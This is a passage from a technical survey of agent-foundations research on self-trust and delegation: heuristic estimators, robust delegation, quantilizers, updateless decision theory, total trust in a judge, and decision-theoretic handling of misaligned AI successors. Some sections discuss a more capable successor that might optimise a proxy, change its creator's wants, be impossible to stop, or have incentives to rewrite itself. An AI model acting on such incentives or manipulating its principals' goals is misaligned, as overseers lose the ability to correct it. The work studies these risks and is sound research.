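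Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that a logical inductor would not change its probability on encountering this argument. It would give such arguments weight only after they had made good predictions. They propose looking for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess based on those arguments. A proof checker is similar, but it outputs no estimate until it is given a complete proof.

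A plausible argument can be wrong. The same reasoning predicts about one pair of consecutive numbers between 10,000 and 10,100 that are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so there are none. A good estimator should assume independence by default and abandon that assumption when someone points out a connection like this. Christiano and colleagues list six properties such an estimator should have, and know of none that has them all.

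The 2022 paper does not include self-trust in this list. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add it as the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90, and the estimator should not be able to tell whether the first digit will raise or lower that guess. When it learns that the first digit is 5, it should move to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true total, 78.

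Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y in the light of a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The first condition, *iterated estimation*, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's guess about what it would think after hearing more arguments should equal what it thinks now. This corresponds to the logical inductor's expectation of no net change, and the insane later self can satisfy it too. The second condition, *error orthogonality*, is stricter. For any other quantity Z, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π,

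G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(Z | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error that will remain after the estimator has heard all the arguments in Π. The condition requires this error to have no predictable connection with any of the estimator's other estimates, because the estimator could use such a connection to improve its answer.

The insane later self fails this condition. Let Y and Z both be 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and let Π₁ be the full set of arguments. If the box is full, the later estimate is 0 and the error is 1, so their product is 0. If the box is empty, the later estimate is 1 and the error is −1, so their product is −1. The average product is −½, but the condition requires it to be 0.

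These conditions would apply to every set of arguments, not only in the limit, so an estimator that met them would avoid one of the main weaknesses of the logical inductor's guarantee. But Christiano and colleagues warn that a program could recognise questions about its own later estimates and repeat its present estimate. It would then satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", without having learned anything about whether its later estimates are reliable.

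They therefore also consider an objective test, which compares estimates with the true values over a known range of problems and requires the errors to average zero, or to be unrelated to chosen predictors. This test is harder to fake, but it may be too hard to pass. In one of their two case studies, the task is to estimate the average product of several related random quantities. They prove that even for a small and simple set of predictors, computing a linear estimator that passes the test exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They find that approximate versions can be feasible under certain assumptions, but leave the general case open.

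More arguments also don't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. In an example from the 2022 paper, A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for their sum. A proof that A is 1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. This is harmless when it happens by chance, because other arguments will tend to correct it. But someone who picks arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed, even if every argument is valid. X therefore has less reason to defer to a later self if someone else chose which arguments that self heard.

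## A weak agent directing a strong one (2017 to 2019)

The self-trust theorem specifies when X should adopt its later self's beliefs. But X also needs that later self to act on its behalf, and a self that knows more may see reasons to do things X would never have agreed to. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, uses the name *robust delegation* for the problems that arise when a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one.

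### Who is in charge

X starts out in control because it decides exactly what Y will be. But Y is far more capable, so once Y is running, X may be unable to stop it or even follow what it is doing. Demski and Garrabrant say that X has all the power in one sense and Y has it in another. They compare this to a royal succession, or to an organisation that has to keep its purpose after its founders are gone.

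X has to tell Y what to aim for, as well as judge choices it can't follow. Suppose X wants chocolate but tells Y to collect as many wrappers as possible, because bars come in wrappers. A weak Y would collect wrapped bars, which is what X wants, but a strong Y might find a way to print wrappers instead. This is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes hard for the measure.

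MIRI describes a partial remedy called a *quantilizer*, which limits how strongly Y optimizes. Suppose X has a large collection of plans that it trusts on the whole, and its instructions overrate these plans by at most 0.01 units on average. Y ranks the plans by those instructions and picks one at random from the top 10 per cent. Even if all the error is in that top tenth, the instructions will overrate Y's choice by at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 units on average. If Y picked from the top 1 per cent, the limit would be 1 unit. A quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, so the safeguard may be lost when it builds one.

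Y has a problem even if it wants to help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to have consistent goals, or may think of them in terms that the adult can see make no sense. It may also seem to want almost anything if the adult asks the right questions. Y could similarly find that X's goals conflict or don't cover a situation X never imagined. It could even make its job easier by changing what X wants, as in MIRI's example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. Y might also be malicious, but Demski and Garrabrant say we don't even know what it would mean for Y not to be.

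An agent that only learns also faces this problem, because its later self is a successor too. Demski and Garrabrant regard learning as the fundamental case. Learning and building a successor probably feel different because people find it much easier to change themselves than to copy themselves and edit the copy.

### Keeping to a plan after learning more

An agent and its later self can disagree about what to do even if they have the same goals and both reason correctly. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

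If Alice sees a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. So before the deal, Alice would commit to hiding every card, but she would want to break that commitment once she saw a low one.

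*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) is a starker example. Demski and colleagues describe a version with smaller sums of money. Omega, a powerful being who can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45,

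and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now costs you $10 and brings you nothing in return.

An agent that judges each act by its current information will refuse to pay. Its earlier self would have wanted it to pay, and would have modified it to do so if it could. By Demski and colleagues' definition of trust, the earlier self doesn't trust the later one.

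*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. Unlike the more usual *updateful* agent, an updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. Garrabrant thinks UDT is basically the only known way to make an agent *reflectively stable*, meaning that its past and future selves never want different things.

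An agent that would refuse to pay once the coin has landed has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, which matters to anyone who wants its properties to last. Many people will still think it foolish to pay after the toss, and they may be right.

### When the coin is a digit of π

Garrabrant points out that standard models of updatelessness assume logical omniscience. In these models, the agent makes new observations but never gets better at reasoning. Its first self can therefore choose a *policy*, which lists an action for every possible observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking.

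The list of possible policies may be enormous. If X gets twenty yes-or-no scanner readings and then opens or leaves a box, the number of policies has more than 300,000 digits. Demski and Garrabrant find it strange to give the smaller, earlier self the much larger problem of choosing among them. But the earlier self can at least understand what it is choosing.

Now suppose Omega uses the millionth decimal digit of π instead of the coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. Before X computes the digit, it gives each outcome a probability of ½, so a commitment to pay is again worth $45. If the later X has computed the digit and found it odd, X is giving up $10 for the sake of a mathematically impossible world in which Omega pays out $100.

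The first self also can't yet list everything its later selves might work out, so it has to choose a complicated program that will keep thinking. Garrabrant argues that updatelessness about logic is hard because the agent has to hand control to a more powerful agent it does not understand, whereas updatelessness about observations is easy because the agent hands control to a simple policy it understands. This makes updatelessness about logic a case of robust delegation. He thinks a solution would need a single centre of control that is simple enough for the earliest self to follow and that the much more powerful later selves continue to serve.

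Garrabrant gives another example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). X can take 5 units or 10, after learning a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 1, X also gets a large bonus, say 100 units, provided that a powerful predictor thinks X would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to gain, so X takes the 10. When the bit is 1, X can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise, so it takes the 10 again. X therefore always gets 10 units. An agent that took the 5 whenever the bit was 0 would average

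½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.5.

Garrabrant argues that an agent that uses a logical inductor in the obvious way will learn to take the 10 almost every time. Before it knows the bit, it would prefer to be a different kind of agent.

In ordinary probability theory, the agent could solve this by setting the observation aside and choosing a policy from its *prior*, the probabilities it started with. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later beliefs are not simply its first beliefs with some possibilities ruled out. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to supply one by making the agent uncertain about which logical theory it was in. The attempt failed because being uncertain about the theory is different from not knowing the result of a computation.

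### When later learning should count

An updateless agent can still use some of what it learns. Demski and colleagues show this with a version of the mugging in which the coin is biased and every bias is equally likely at the start. Omega first lets you watch some demonstration tosses, then makes the toss that counts. Let q be your probability for heads after the demonstration.

In Version A, if the final toss is tails, Omega considers what you would have done on heads *after seeing the same demonstration*. Paying after that demonstration is worth

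(1 − q) × 100 − q × 10 = 100 − 110q.

This is positive when q is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent, so you should pay below that threshold and refuse above it. If you see h heads in n tosses, q is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in eight tosses, q is 9/10 and you should pay. After nine in nine, it is exactly 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten in ten, it is 11/12 and you should refuse.

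In Version B, if the final toss is tails, Omega gives you the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, across every demonstration you might have seen. Suppose a demonstration has probability r. A policy of paying after seeing it costs you at most $10r on average. The policy also raises your chance of getting the $100 by r when the final toss is tails, which happens half the time overall, so it gains you $50r on average. Paying is therefore the better policy whatever you see, even after a hundred heads in a row.

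The earlier self should let the later self act on what it learns in Version A but not in Version B, because Omega takes the demonstration into account only in Version A. More generally, Demski and colleagues say that UDT acts on what it has learned when its choice has a negligible effect on both the likelihood of the other possible observations and how well things go after them. They want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but they have no general rule for this because it is unclear what counts as an "observation" when an agent changes its mind by thinking.

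### A poor prior that rules for ever

UDT lets an agent's first beliefs keep governing its choices, and a bounded agent's first beliefs may be very bad. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", because a logical inductor can begin with almost any beliefs.

Demski develops the objection in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). An agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange possibilities. One of Demski's examples is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. Suppose X's first self gives Lizard World a 5 per cent probability and Earth 95 per cent. The lizards will pay X $1,000 if its policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. Refusing is worth 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, while paying is worth 0.95 × $45 = $42.75. X therefore refuses, even once it is certain that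 it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard.

An updateful agent would disregard the lizards once it knew where it was. Such agents can also have trouble with remote possibilities, such as a heaven or hell that depends on what they do. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski accepts this but thinks the problem is significantly worse for UDT.

In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and uses the same coin toss. It asks you for $100 each week, and it would have given you $10,000 a week if the coin had landed the other way. UDT pays every time. After a hundred weeks, you have given up $10,000 for the sake of a world you have known since the first week isn't real. Demski expects readers to feel even less comfortable if Omega uses the same digit of π every week.

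A defender of UDT can reply that it gives up money here only when its prior provides a good reason to, and that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski answers that a good reason according to the prior may not be a good reason. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own later beliefs will be, without knowing what those beliefs are. This seems right for a bounded agent, since an X that expects to reason better later has little reason to settle everything using its current guesses.

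### A policy that uses later beliefs

One response, described in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), is for the early self to decide only how later beliefs will be used. For example, a logical inductor might run until day 20 and use its beliefs at that point to choose a program. The inductor then runs until day 1,048,576, and the program turns the inductor's beliefs on that day into an action. The program might take whichever action then looks best, or include exceptions such as "pay Omega even if the digit turns out to be odd".

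This handles the mugging with a digit of π, as long as the digit is too hard to compute by day 20. It also helps when the predictor is weaker than the agent. Suppose a predictor puts money in a box if it expects X not to take a second, smaller prize. Before choosing, a powerful X can work out whether the box is full, so it has no reason to leave the smaller prize. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. But if X fixes its policy while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, X can commit to leaving the smaller prize, and the predictor fills the box.

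The main weakness is the choice of day. If X chooses its policy too early, its beliefs may still be nonsense, and if it chooses too late, it may already know the digit. Demski offers no principled way to find a good day, and he calls the method a "dirty trick". *UDT1.01* explores a related idea, in which the early self's beliefs are an algorithm that later selves can query. Timing is still a problem, because the algorithm could work out the digit if given enough computing time, and its answer would then no longer reflect early ignorance.

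The agent also can't reconsider its policy after choosing it. That policy may lead the agent to copy better policies when it finds them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still have some kind of reflective consistency.

### Revising the prior

A different response is to let the agent correct its prior. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but a bounded agent will think of new possibilities later. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish two ways to handle this. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its original plan, while an *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the plan it would have chosen under that prior.

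One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She commits to daring whatever happens, since a sensible predictor will foresee this and swerve. But she sees her opponent dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that there might be "crazy" predictors who always dare.

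A closed-minded Alice dares and crashes. An open-minded Alice works out the probability p she should have given at the start to the predictor being crazy. Always daring would then have been worth −10p, while swerving against an opponent who dares would have been worth −1. If p is above 1/10, she swerves. If p is 1/20, she dares, even though she can see that her opponent is daring. She has revised her prior, but she still does not update on seeing her opponent dare.

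A predictor can exploit this flexibility. Suppose Alice would set p at ½. A sane predictor can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and Alice gets −1 when a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation and also follow the best plan by its revised prior. They prefer the best plan, which seems reasonable if crazy predictors are common enough to be worth worrying about. When a commenter objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, Macé and colleagues replied that the agent loses no expected value by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

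That answer depends on knowing how to choose the new prior, which their proposal leaves open. One popular rule keeps the ratios between old probabilities the same. If Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after she first hears of hail. Macé and colleagues mention critics who object that a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Philosophers also disagree about whether standard probability theory needs to change. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues that it is already well suited to new possibilities. Macé and colleagues don't deal with logical uncertainty in detail, so their proposal does not yet specify how X should revise its beliefs about uncomputed digits of π.

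Becoming aware of new possibilities also doesn't help with Lizard World, which was in the prior from the start. To fix that problem, X has to decide that its prior gave the lizards too much weight. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the proposal's originators said they had meant to allow this kind of revision too, through reflection on how to set priors.

Demski suggests letting the agent update on everything it learns, but only after a delay. Suppose X takes each fact into account a year after learning it. If Omega keeps using the same coin toss, X pays for 52 weeks, loses $5,200 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, X hasn't taken that week's result into account when it decides, so it keeps paying and keeps the benefits of being someone who pays. X also stops caring about the lizards a year after it learns that it is on Earth.

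The delay is arbitrary, and X's earlier self would object to it. From the standpoint of the first week, each refusal to pay on the old coin loses ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 in expectation. X therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself as a fully updateless agent before the year is up. Demski replies that nobody had shown UDT itself to be free of such incentives, and that an agent with a broad, poor prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Open-minded agents have a similar problem. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent might want to become closed-minded if open-mindedness took too much computation, if the agent expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or if other agents would respond better to a fixed policy.

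## When it is rational to defer to a better-informed judge (1984 to 2026)

If X lets its later self correct its prior, it needs a way to tell whether that self has learned something or merely changed its mind. Philosophers treat this as a question about *deference*, which means relying on a judge's opinions in place of one's own. The judge could be a later self, a weather forecaster or a newly built Y. Philosophers now have an exact condition for deferring to a judge on every decision, but a bounded agent may be unable to tell whether the condition holds.

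### Van Fraassen's principle and its exceptions

Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known principle of deference in 1984. Let P be X's probabilities now and P′ its probabilities at some later time. For any sentence A and number r,

P(A, given that P′(A) = r) = r.

If X learned only that tomorrow it would give a box a 90 per cent chance of being full, it should give the box the same chance today. So X's present probability must equal the average of its possible later ones.

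Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a box is full. Today X assigns a probability of ½ to the box being full, but X is sure that it will assign 0.9 tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from X today for 50 cents and sell it back tomorrow for 90 cents. X loses 40 cents whether or not the box is full, and the bookmaker needs no information that X lacks.

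Critics soon found later selves that nobody should follow.

- *Forgetting.* William Talbott pointed out in 1991 that you may be certain you had spaghetti for dinner tonight, yet know that in a year you will remember only how often you used to eat it. If that was one night in ten, the principle requires you to be 10 per cent confident now, with the plate still in front of you.
- *Drugs.* David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people certain they can fly. If you learn that you are about to take it, you should not become certain that you can fly.
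- *Bias.* A driver may know that after six drinks she will be 95 per cent confident of getting home safely. She should plan for the overconfidence and leave her keys at home.

The betting argument proves too much, because it applies to all three cases. In each case the earlier and later selves together can lose money to a bookmaker, but that doesn't make the earlier self unreasonable. A sensible X would keep its drugged self away from bookmakers rather than adopt that self's beliefs in advance.

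The usual response is to restrict the principle to later selves that learn and reason well. If X is certain that it will forget nothing, receive only true evidence and revise its probabilities correctly, the principle follows from the laws of probability. For example, suppose X thinks a box is equally likely to be full or empty, and tomorrow it will use a scanner that is right 80 per cent of the time. If X learns today that it will then give a probability of 0.8 to the box being full, it can infer that the scanner will read "full", so it should adopt that probability now.

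This restriction deals with the counterexamples but makes the principle less useful, because X can apply it only after deciding that its later self will reason well, which is much of what X wanted to find out. The derivation also assumes that the later self will know exactly what it has learned and what it believes as a result.

### A judge that is unsure of itself

Many good judges don't meet that last assumption. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies *modest* experts, who are not certain that their opinions are the ones that deserve deference. An expert may be modest because she doesn't know that she is the best-informed person in the room, or because she is unsure how confident her own evidence should make her.

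One of their examples has three possible worlds. Suppose a bar of chocolate is in a red, green or blue box, and X thinks each is equally likely. Y has examined the boxes, and its probabilities depend on where the bar is:

| Where the bar is | Y's probability for red | Y's probability for green | Y's probability for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Green box | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
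| Blue box | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

X and Y both know the table. But Y cannot read its own beliefs exactly, so it does not know which row describes it.

Now X learns that Y's probabilities are 8/16, 4/16 and 4/16. Only the first row fits, so X should be certain that the bar is in the red box. Van Fraassen's principle, with Y's probabilities in place of P′, would require X to assign that box a probability of only ½. The same conflict arises with any modest judge, because anyone who learns what the judge believes learns a fact that the judge is unsure of. Yet X would do well to let Y choose a box, because Y gives the highest probability to the right one in every row, while X on its own would find the bar only a third of the time.

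A popular repair is for X to adopt the opinions Y would have *if Y also learned what its own beliefs were*. In this example, Y would then be certain of the right box, and so would X. But this version permits deference to hopeless judges. Suppose there are two boxes and Y always gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong one. If Y learned its own beliefs, it too would work out where the bar was, so Y satisfies the repaired principle. Y's probability for each box even has the right average, since ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½. Yet if X let Y bet on a box, Y would lose every time, like the insane later self that becomes certain of the opposite of what it has worked out.

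### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone's opinions means preferring to let that person decide. An agent X defers completely to a judge Y if, for every list of options, X expects at least as much utility from letting Y choose as from any option X could pick itself. X makes this comparison before learning what Y believes.

They show that this is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called *total trust*. Let Q be any quantity whose value depends on how things are, such as the payoff of a bet, and let t be any number. X totally trusts Y if

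E[Q, given that Y's estimate of Q is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the value that X expects. Learning that Y's estimate is high must make X's estimate at least that high. Because the condition covers every quantity, including negative ones, it also guarantees that a low estimate from Y makes X's estimate at least that low.

The condition allows for modesty because X may end up more confident than Y. Let Q be 1 if the bar is in the red box and 0 otherwise. If X learns that Y's estimate of Q is at least ½, X can be certain of red, so X's estimate is 1, which is above ½. If X learns only that Y's estimate is at least 5/16, the bar could be in the red or the green box, so X's estimate is ½, which is above 5/16. The judge that always favours the wrong box fails the condition, because its estimate for red is 0.8 only when the bar is in another box.

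### Why the two conditions are equivalent

One half of the proof shows that if X does not totally trust Y, there is some decision X would rather make itself. Suppose X expects a bet to be worth only 2 units on average when Y's estimate of it is at least 3. Y must choose between the bet and a sure payment just under 3, close enough to 3 that Y takes the bet only when its estimate is at least 3. In those cases X would rather have the payment, and in all other cases Y takes the payment anyway. X therefore expects to do better by always taking the payment than by letting Y choose.

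The other half shows that if X totally trusts Y, no such decision exists. Leaving aside ties, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a list of options from which X would rather take a fixed option than let Y choose. X then expects that option to beat whatever Y will pick.
2. By total trust, there must be some possible state of Y in which Y expects this too. (If Y's estimate of the advantage were certain to be zero or less, X's would have to be zero or less as well.) This can happen because a modest Y may not know what it will pick.
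3. Compare every option in every possible state of Y, and find the largest advantage that Y ever expects an option to have over its own pick. Call the option A and the advantage m, which is more than zero.
4. In any state where Y expects A to have this advantage, A must be Y's favourite option, because a better one would have an even larger advantage. So in those states Y picks A.
5. The real advantage of A over Y's pick in those states is therefore zero. But total trust requires X to expect an advantage of at least m when Y's estimate is at least m. This is a contradiction, so there was no such list of options.

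### Checking the three boxes

Total trust covers infinitely many quantities, so X could never check them one at a time. Dorst and colleagues also prove a test that takes only a few calculations. Call the opinions Y would have if it learned which row described it Y's *informed* opinions for that row. In the three-box example these are just certainty about the right box. When Y considers every row possible, as it does here, X totally trusts Y exactly when two things hold:

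- Each row is a weighted average of its own informed opinions and the other rows.
- X's probabilities are a weighted average of the rows.

The green row passes because it equals ⅓ of "certainly green", plus 7/12 of the red row, plus 1/12 of the blue row. In the first column, for example, (7/12 × 8 + 1/12 × 4)/16 = 5/16, as it should. The other two rows also have suitable weights, and X's own probabilities are ¼ of the red row, ⅓ of the green row and 5/12 of the blue row. X should therefore let Y make any decision that depends on where the bar is.

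If the green row changes slightly, to 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, Y still gives the right box a probability of ½ in every row. But the weights needed for the green row are now ⅓, 5/6 and −1/6. An average cannot include a negative weight, so Y fails the test.

A single bet shows the fault. It pays 5 units if the bar is in the red box, loses 1 if the bar is in the green box, and loses 10 if the bar is in the blue box. Y refuses the bet in the red row, where it expects to lose 0.25 units, and in the blue row, where it expects to lose 4. It accepts in the green row, where it expects to gain 0.125 because it gives the blue box too little weight. Y therefore accepts only when the bar is in the green box, where the bet loses 1 unit. X would lose an average of ⅓ of a unit by letting Y decide, and nothing by refusing the bet. With the original green row, Y would expect to lose about 0.8 units and would refuse.

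This example also shows why total trust has to cover quantities as well as sentences. With the changed row, if X learns that Y's probability for a statement about the bar's location is at least t, X's probability for that statement is still at least t. Dorst conjectured in 2020 that a condition on sentences, extended to conditional probabilities, would be enough, but he and his colleagues later found a counterexample with the help of a computer.

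They also connect total trust to accuracy. X totally trusts Y exactly when X expects Y's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on *every* reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if agents always expect their own estimates to score best on it. A single measure isn't enough to establish total trust. In one example, X thinks that when Y is 90 per cent confident of something, Y is right only 80 per cent of the time, yet X still expects Y's squared error on every statement to be no greater than its own. So X may have good reason not to let a judge decide everything, even if the judge scores better than X on one measure.

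### What X needs before it can apply the condition

X can totally trust a fool if it has the wrong table. Even with the right table, the theorem makes two strong assumptions.

The first is that Y uses X's utilities. In the proof, Y always picks the option it believes has the highest payoff to X, so the proof does not cover a Y that collects only wrappers.

The second assumption is that X has coherent probabilities for every combination of what Y might believe and how the world might be. That is easy with three boxes and three rows. With thirty boxes, each full or empty, there are more than a billion possible worlds. The table would need a row and a column for each world, which makes more than 10¹⁸ numbers. X could do without most of them only if Y's beliefs followed a simple pattern that X knew.

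Coherence is a problem even when there are few worlds, because a coherent X would already know the millionth digit of π and would have nothing to learn from a Y that had computed it. One could treat "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as two possible worlds, but X's probabilities would then have to be consistent across every calculation connected with the digit, which a bounded agent can't ensure. So the theorem in its standard form covers a Y with more evidence better than a Y that has only thought for longer.

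Total trust also limits how modest Y can be. According to Dorst and colleagues, when a judge worth deferring to in this way is certain of something, it must also be certain that it is certain. This is a form of positive introspection, the law that Ahrenbach dropped to escape Löb's theorem, so X could not totally trust an agent that X thought might violate this law.

### Total trust and the self-trust theorem

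The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has the same form as total trust in a later self, apart from the theorem's error terms. Here Q is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

Both conditions use a threshold for a similar reason. If X knew Y's exact beliefs, X could outdo Y in the three-box example. Garrabrant and colleagues found a similar problem with a sentence that refers to its own later probability.

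The two results differ in most other respects. Total trust holds exactly and immediately, but philosophers have to assume that X's opinions of Y satisfy it. A logical inductor doesn't need that assumption, but it comes to trust only its own later self, and only in the long run. It also doesn't need a complete table of its later beliefs, so its guarantee suits a bounded agent better.

The self-trust theorem applies to sentences, and the changed green row shows that trust in every sentence may not justify handing over every decision. It may be possible to close that gap. The reasoning behind the theorem starts from the value the inductor expects a quantity to have, so a similar result probably holds for quantities with a limited range.

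### When the judge wants something else

People often rely on experts whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges a fee. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when this makes sense for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, published in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They drop the assumption of shared utilities and consider how accurate Y's beliefs are, how closely its values match X's, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options open to it. X may be uncertain about all three.

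The first result gives a condition for handing over every decision. Suppose X learned exactly what Y believes and wants. X should let Y make every decision only if, whenever X would then strictly prefer one act to another, Y would prefer it too. The argument resembles the first half of the earlier proof. If X and Y disagreed about a pair of acts, someone could construct a choice in which only that disagreement mattered, and X would lose by letting Y decide. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the proof in an extended version under the same title. The proof relies on a rich set of possible acts and assumes that Y is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, which excludes modest judges.

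Herrmann and colleagues correctly conclude that handing over everything requires near-perfect alignment, but a misalignment can violate that requirement while doing little harm. Suppose Y shares X's goals except that it also values each wrapper at 0.1 units. Given a choice between an unwrapped bar worth 5 units to X and a wrapped one worth 4.95, Y takes the wrapped bar. X loses only 0.05 units, but that one choice is enough for Y to fail the requirement.

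The second result concerns one kind of decision, or the mix of decisions X expects to face. Most deference is limited in this way, and it requires much less. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, a judge learns for certain whether a statement is true half the time, and otherwise gives it a probability of 0.6 when it should give 0.5. X should not adopt the 0.6, but it would still benefit from letting the judge take or refuse bets on the statement, because the gain from the cases where the judge knows the answer outweighs the loss from its slight overconfidence in the others.

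Herrmann and colleagues compare X's choices with Y's by scoring decisions to accept or refuse a gamble. The *loss* is the average cost of mistakes, which include accepting a gamble that loses and refusing one that would have won. The *gain* is the average winnings from gambles rightly accepted. The score is the loss minus the gain, so a lower score is better. X should let Y decide if Y's score on the gambles Y would face is no higher than X's score on the gambles X would face.

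In their clearest example, X and Y have the same beliefs and values, but Y can reach two boxes that X cannot. Each agent opens a box if the box's average payoff is zero or more. The payoffs listed for a box are equally likely, and each agent is equally likely to face any box it can reach.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average payoff | Decision | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
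| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Y only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Y only |

X has a loss of 2.56 and a gain of 2.67, which gives it a score of −0.11. Y has a loss of 1.53 and a gain of 3.1, which gives it a score of −1.57, so X should hand over.

If Y wants a fee, its interests differ from X's. Herrmann and colleagues point out that X should still defer to Y if the fee is smaller than the advantage of doing so. That advantage has to be measured as the increase in X's average winnings, not the difference between the scores. X earns an average of 0.67 units per box alone and would earn 1.9 with Y deciding, an increase of 1.23 before the fee. The scores differ by 1.46 because they also penalise X for the winnings it misses by leaving box 3 shut. With a fee of 1 unit, X would keep 0.9, more than the 0.67 it earns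 alone, so it should defer. With a fee of 1.3, it would keep only 0.6 and should not defer, even though the fee is less than the difference in scores.

Misalignment can also cancel out the benefit of better information. In another of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 units. X would open it and average 2 units. Y learns one amount that is not in the box, and with X's values it would average 2.33. But Y is equally likely to enjoy opening boxes by 4 units or dislike it by 3, so it sometimes opens a box it should leave shut, or the reverse. Its choices average 1.92 units for X, slightly less than X would get alone.

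Wide reach can make even a hostile Y worth using, if Y's worst option is still better for X than X's own best option. It can also make a perfectly aligned Y a bad choice, if Y's abilities lead it into worse situations than X would ever face. X therefore has to estimate which decisions Y will face, including some with options X has never thought of. This is the estimate a weaker agent is least able to make about a stronger one. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that X could learn by handing over some decisions, keeping others and comparing the results, but they expect this to help less as the stakes rise.

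## Expected-utility agents that trust their later choices (2024 to 2026)

X can use total trust to work out when to let a judge decide, but X has to supply its own opinion of the judge. If the judge is X's later self, X at least knows what rule that self will use to choose. In *Understanding Trust*, drafted in 2024 and finished in March 2025, Demski and colleagues ask when this knowledge is enough for an agent not to want to rewrite itself. Earlier work on tiling mostly studied agents that act on proofs, and so ran into the Löbian obstacle. The agents in this paper maximise expected utility instead. Demski and colleagues describe their three main theorems as "mathematical sketches".

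### What an edit does

An agent in this model has a set of possible observations and a list of available actions for each one. Anything it remembers counts as part of what it observes. Some actions are *self-modifying*, meaning they fix what the agent will do at some other observation.

Suppose X makes two choices a day. At noon it can either open a small box or edit its code. At midnight it must open either a left-hand box or a right-hand box. X's policy is to edit its code at noon so that at midnight it opens the right-hand box instead of the left-hand one it would otherwise have opened.

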